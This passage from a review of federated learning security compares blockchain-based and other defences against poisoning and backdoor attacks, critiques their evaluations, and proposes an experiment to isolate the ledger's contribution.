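3. A smart contract takes the second-to-last layer of each model, compresses it with a small neural network and measures how similar it is to the same layer of the previous global model.
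4. The contract divides the clients into two clusters by similarity and averages only the models in the larger one.

Phan and colleagues claim a formal privacy guarantee, based on the standard formula

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ is the most the update can change when the private data changes, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the privacy limit fails. If Δ is 1 and δ is 0.00001, a privacy budget of 1 requires a σ of about 4.8, which is 24 times PenTiDef's maximum. Phan and colleagues do not report the privacy budget they achieved. Because σ is random, it will sometimes be close to zero.

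Another problem is that, by the paper's own classification, the guarantee covers the combined result, not the individual updates that PenTiDef's filter reads. The noise from all the clients adds up in the combined result, so with 20 clients and equal noise, it contains about 4.5 times as much noise as one update. Whoever runs the filter therefore sees each client's data with much less protection.

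The noise lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 after the early rounds. With 40% of clients malicious, PenTiDef scored between 0.86 and 0.97 across the attacks and datasets, compared with 0.37–0.71 without a defence. These results provide little evidence about backdoors, because the paper does not report backdoor accuracy and the backdoor it tested had a far more visible effect than a typical one. The trigger was an unusually high average value in the network data, and the undefended model's score fell to between 0.44 and 0.69 in the backdoor tests.

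*Robust blockchain-based federated learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) relies on protected hardware instead. Its smart contract runs on Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes execute contracts inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The contract can therefore apply Krum, the median or a trimmed mean to the actual updates while keeping them secret from the node operators. The system's accuracy was similar to that of SABLE, an existing scheme. *Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also combines protected hardware with a blockchain, but uses the hardware mainly to move heavy computation off the chain.

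With this approach, participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to read the sealed area. They still need enough honest clients, because Krum and the median have the same limits inside a processor as outside it. Hiding the updates also makes later checks harder, because an outsider cannot repeat the aggregation, and investigators cannot use a tracing method like BlockFLA's unless someone has kept readable copies.

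*SRFed* shows that a system can filter encrypted updates without a ledger. Clients encrypt their models so that a server can calculate how closely each layer aligns with the corresponding layer of the global model without reading it. The server then clusters the results and excludes suspicious models. Lu assumes that the server may be curious but follows the protocol. A ledger could help where that assumption fails, but *SRFed* does not test adding one.

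### Small models, few clients and simple attacks

Most tests of blockchain designs use easy conditions. VBFL's and DBFL's main experiments used MNIST digits, IID data and no more than 20 participants. The only backdoor trigger DBFL tested was a five-by-five-pixel "@". Li, Lan and colleagues describe newer attacks with invisible triggers, triggers optimised to affect the model more strongly, and poisoned images that keep plausible labels. DBFL's result provides no direct evidence about these attacks.

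Settings that work in one experiment may fail in another. When *PoCQ* re-tested VBFL on non-IID tissue images, the published threshold rejected almost every honest update and the model stopped improving. *PoCQ* therefore used the loosest setting at which VBFL still trained, and VBFL then excluded none of the poisoned updates from two attacks that used knowledge of the honest updates.

Another gap is that existing blockchain designs mainly suit models with at most tens of millions of parameters, according to Lin and colleagues. For BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million parameters, they found that the memory a validator needs to check every update at once rose from 18 to 170 gigabytes as the number of workers grew. A vote that works for small image classifiers may therefore require more memory than most participants in a larger project have.

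Research on defences without a blockchain has similar problems. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examined the experiments in 50 papers from leading venues and identified six common weaknesses.

| Weakness | Approximate share of papers |
|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST, which is naturally hard to poison | 30% |
| Using IID data | 50% |
| Using a training method that learns slowly | 40% |
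| No test with a very large population of devices | 76% |
| Using only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | 40% |
| Reporting only overall accuracy, not results for each client | 96% |

DBFL's backdoor test has all of these weaknesses except slow training. The last weakness is especially serious for DBFL because its participants can compute different models from the same block.

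Khan and colleagues also measured how much such choices matter. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With a faster training method, the same attack reduced it only from 98% to 96%. An experimenter who changed the training method and the defence together could easily credit the defence with this improvement.

Overall accuracy can understate the damage from an attack when some classes are rare. In a test on images where one class had ten times as many examples as each of the others, accuracy under attack was 48% overall but only 27% when every class counted equally. This matters for medical data like the hospital records in the Sybil experiment, only about 2% of which recorded a death.

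Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate the danger. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that simple defences with little overhead worked well against untargeted poisoning under the conditions of large commercial systems. Khan and colleagues found much the same with about 300,000 simulated users of the website Stack Overflow. An attack by 20% of them did serious damage, but the attacker would have to control about 60,000 devices. When fewer than 5% were malicious, even plain averaging was unaffected.

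That reassurance does not apply to most of the blockchain designs. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10% of the clients. On a network that anyone can join, an attacker can create thousands of identities without compromising any devices. Both studies also examined untargeted attacks, but a backdoor can succeed with far fewer malicious clients.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that researchers should not claim practical robustness based on tests with simplified systems or idealised participation. It also criticises relying on a single score from the end of training, because an attack's success can vary from round to round, as in the robust learning rate's unstable results on CIFAR-10.

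### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows how a filter works can try to stay within its limits. Khan and colleagues designed such an attack against FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. The table shows the results with federated averaging when 20% of clients were malicious.

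| Dataset | Attackers missed | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% |

FLDetector caught every attacker in only two of the 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers, and in those two it also removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients.

Such mistakes also weaken recovery after an attack. FedRecover tries to rebuild a clean model from stored updates after someone has identified the attackers. In one test, the model was 82% accurate without an attack. When the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 30% of the honest clients, the recovered model was only 67% accurate. Tracing and rollback with a ledger have the same problem.

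The attack that exploits the robust learning rate's reversals showed that DBFL's aggregation rule is also vulnerable, but the DBFL paper doesn't test any attack of this kind. PenTiDef's experiments include attacks tailored to Krum and the median, but PenTiDef uses neither, so those attacks are not adapted to its filter. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that stealthy, adaptive and colluding attackers need further study.

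A transparent ledger may help attackers adapt. DBFL's blocks show participants what honest updates looked like in every earlier round, and FedBlock's public contract reveals how it uses trust scores. PoCQ limits this by using commitments and keeping full updates off the chain. Attackers can still learn from earlier rounds and from the updates they judge as validators.

An attack weak enough to pass a filter is sometimes harmless. PoCQ caught 13% of noisy updates at one noise level and 93% when the noise was twice as strong, but the weaker noise barely affected accuracy. A weak backdoor can still do harm because it can build up over many rounds.

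### What FedBlockParadox compared

Different papers use different data, models and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. *SoK*, a benchmarking study from February 2025, makes this criticism of research on poisoning in general. Digregorio, Bleggi and colleagues (2025), in *FedBlockParadox*, make it about blockchain designs and offer an open-source simulator as a remedy. Researchers can combine the following parts:

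| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Consensus | Proof of work, proof of stake or a committee |
| Validation | Accept everything, test accuracy on shared or private data, or compare updates with Multi-Krum |
| Aggregation | Federated averaging, mean or median |
| Attack | Flipped labels, targeted data poisoning or added noise |
| Data | MNIST or CIFAR-10, with a chosen mix of IID and non-IID shares |

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. The option to accept every update lets researchers run a blockchain without a filter.

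The published experiments are preliminary. Digregorio and colleagues compare the three consensus methods in three bar charts, one for each type of attack. The share of malicious nodes was 10% for noise, 33% for data poisoning and 45% for flipped labels. They give no exact accuracy figures and do not identify a best method.

The FedBlockParadox charts combine results from different datasets, aggregation rules and other settings, so a difference between two bars might come from the consensus method or from those settings. The listed options do not include an ordinary server, and the listed attacks all come from nodes that send bad updates. FedBlockParadox provides a common tool for testing these systems, but its first results do not show whether a blockchain improves resistance to poisoning.

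### An experiment that would isolate the ledger

DBFL's experiment did not separate the effect of the ledger from that of the filter. To separate them, an experiment would run the same filter and plain averaging, each with and without a chain. Adding a server that publishes signed updates in a public log would show whether any benefit of the chain comes from keeping a public record or from having many nodes agree on each block.

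Each system would be run with no attack, with malicious clients, with a malicious coordinator, and with clients who collude with the coordinator. The coordinator is the server in the first two systems and the winning miner on the chain. The table shows the expected results, based on the mechanisms described so far and assuming that the updates remain available and most of the chain's nodes are honest.

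| Attack | Ordinary server | Server with a public log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients send backdoored updates | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter |
| Coordinator publishes a false average | Clients may not notice | Clients can detect it | Nodes can detect and reject it |
| Coordinator omits honest updates | Clients may not notice | Senders can see the omission | Depends on the rules for a valid block |
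| Coordinator omits honest updates to help malicious clients | Filter may fail | Filter may fail, but leaves evidence | Depends on the block rules and the filter |

All systems should use the same clients, data, starting model and filter settings, including any noise or clipping. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat DBFL's problem. Each combination needs several runs, since many of the differences reported so far are small enough to be due to chance. Researchers should record clean and backdoor accuracy in every round, and report the worst result for any participant as well as the average. Some attackers should know how the filter works.

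The number of compromised machines also has to vary, because an attacker needs only one machine to control a server but may need several to control a chain. Testing one, three and six dishonest nodes out of ten would show when the chain loses its advantage over a server. Some runs should include delayed messages and forks, because a chain that works only when every node is online does not replace a server in realistic conditions.

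García-Márquez and colleagues have already run part of this experiment, testing plain averaging and Krum with and without a chain. However, their miners all followed the rules, so the tests covered only attacks by clients, against which a ledger helps least. Researchers could use FedBlockParadox for the blockchain half of the remaining tests if they added an ordinary server for comparison and miners that falsify or withhold updates.
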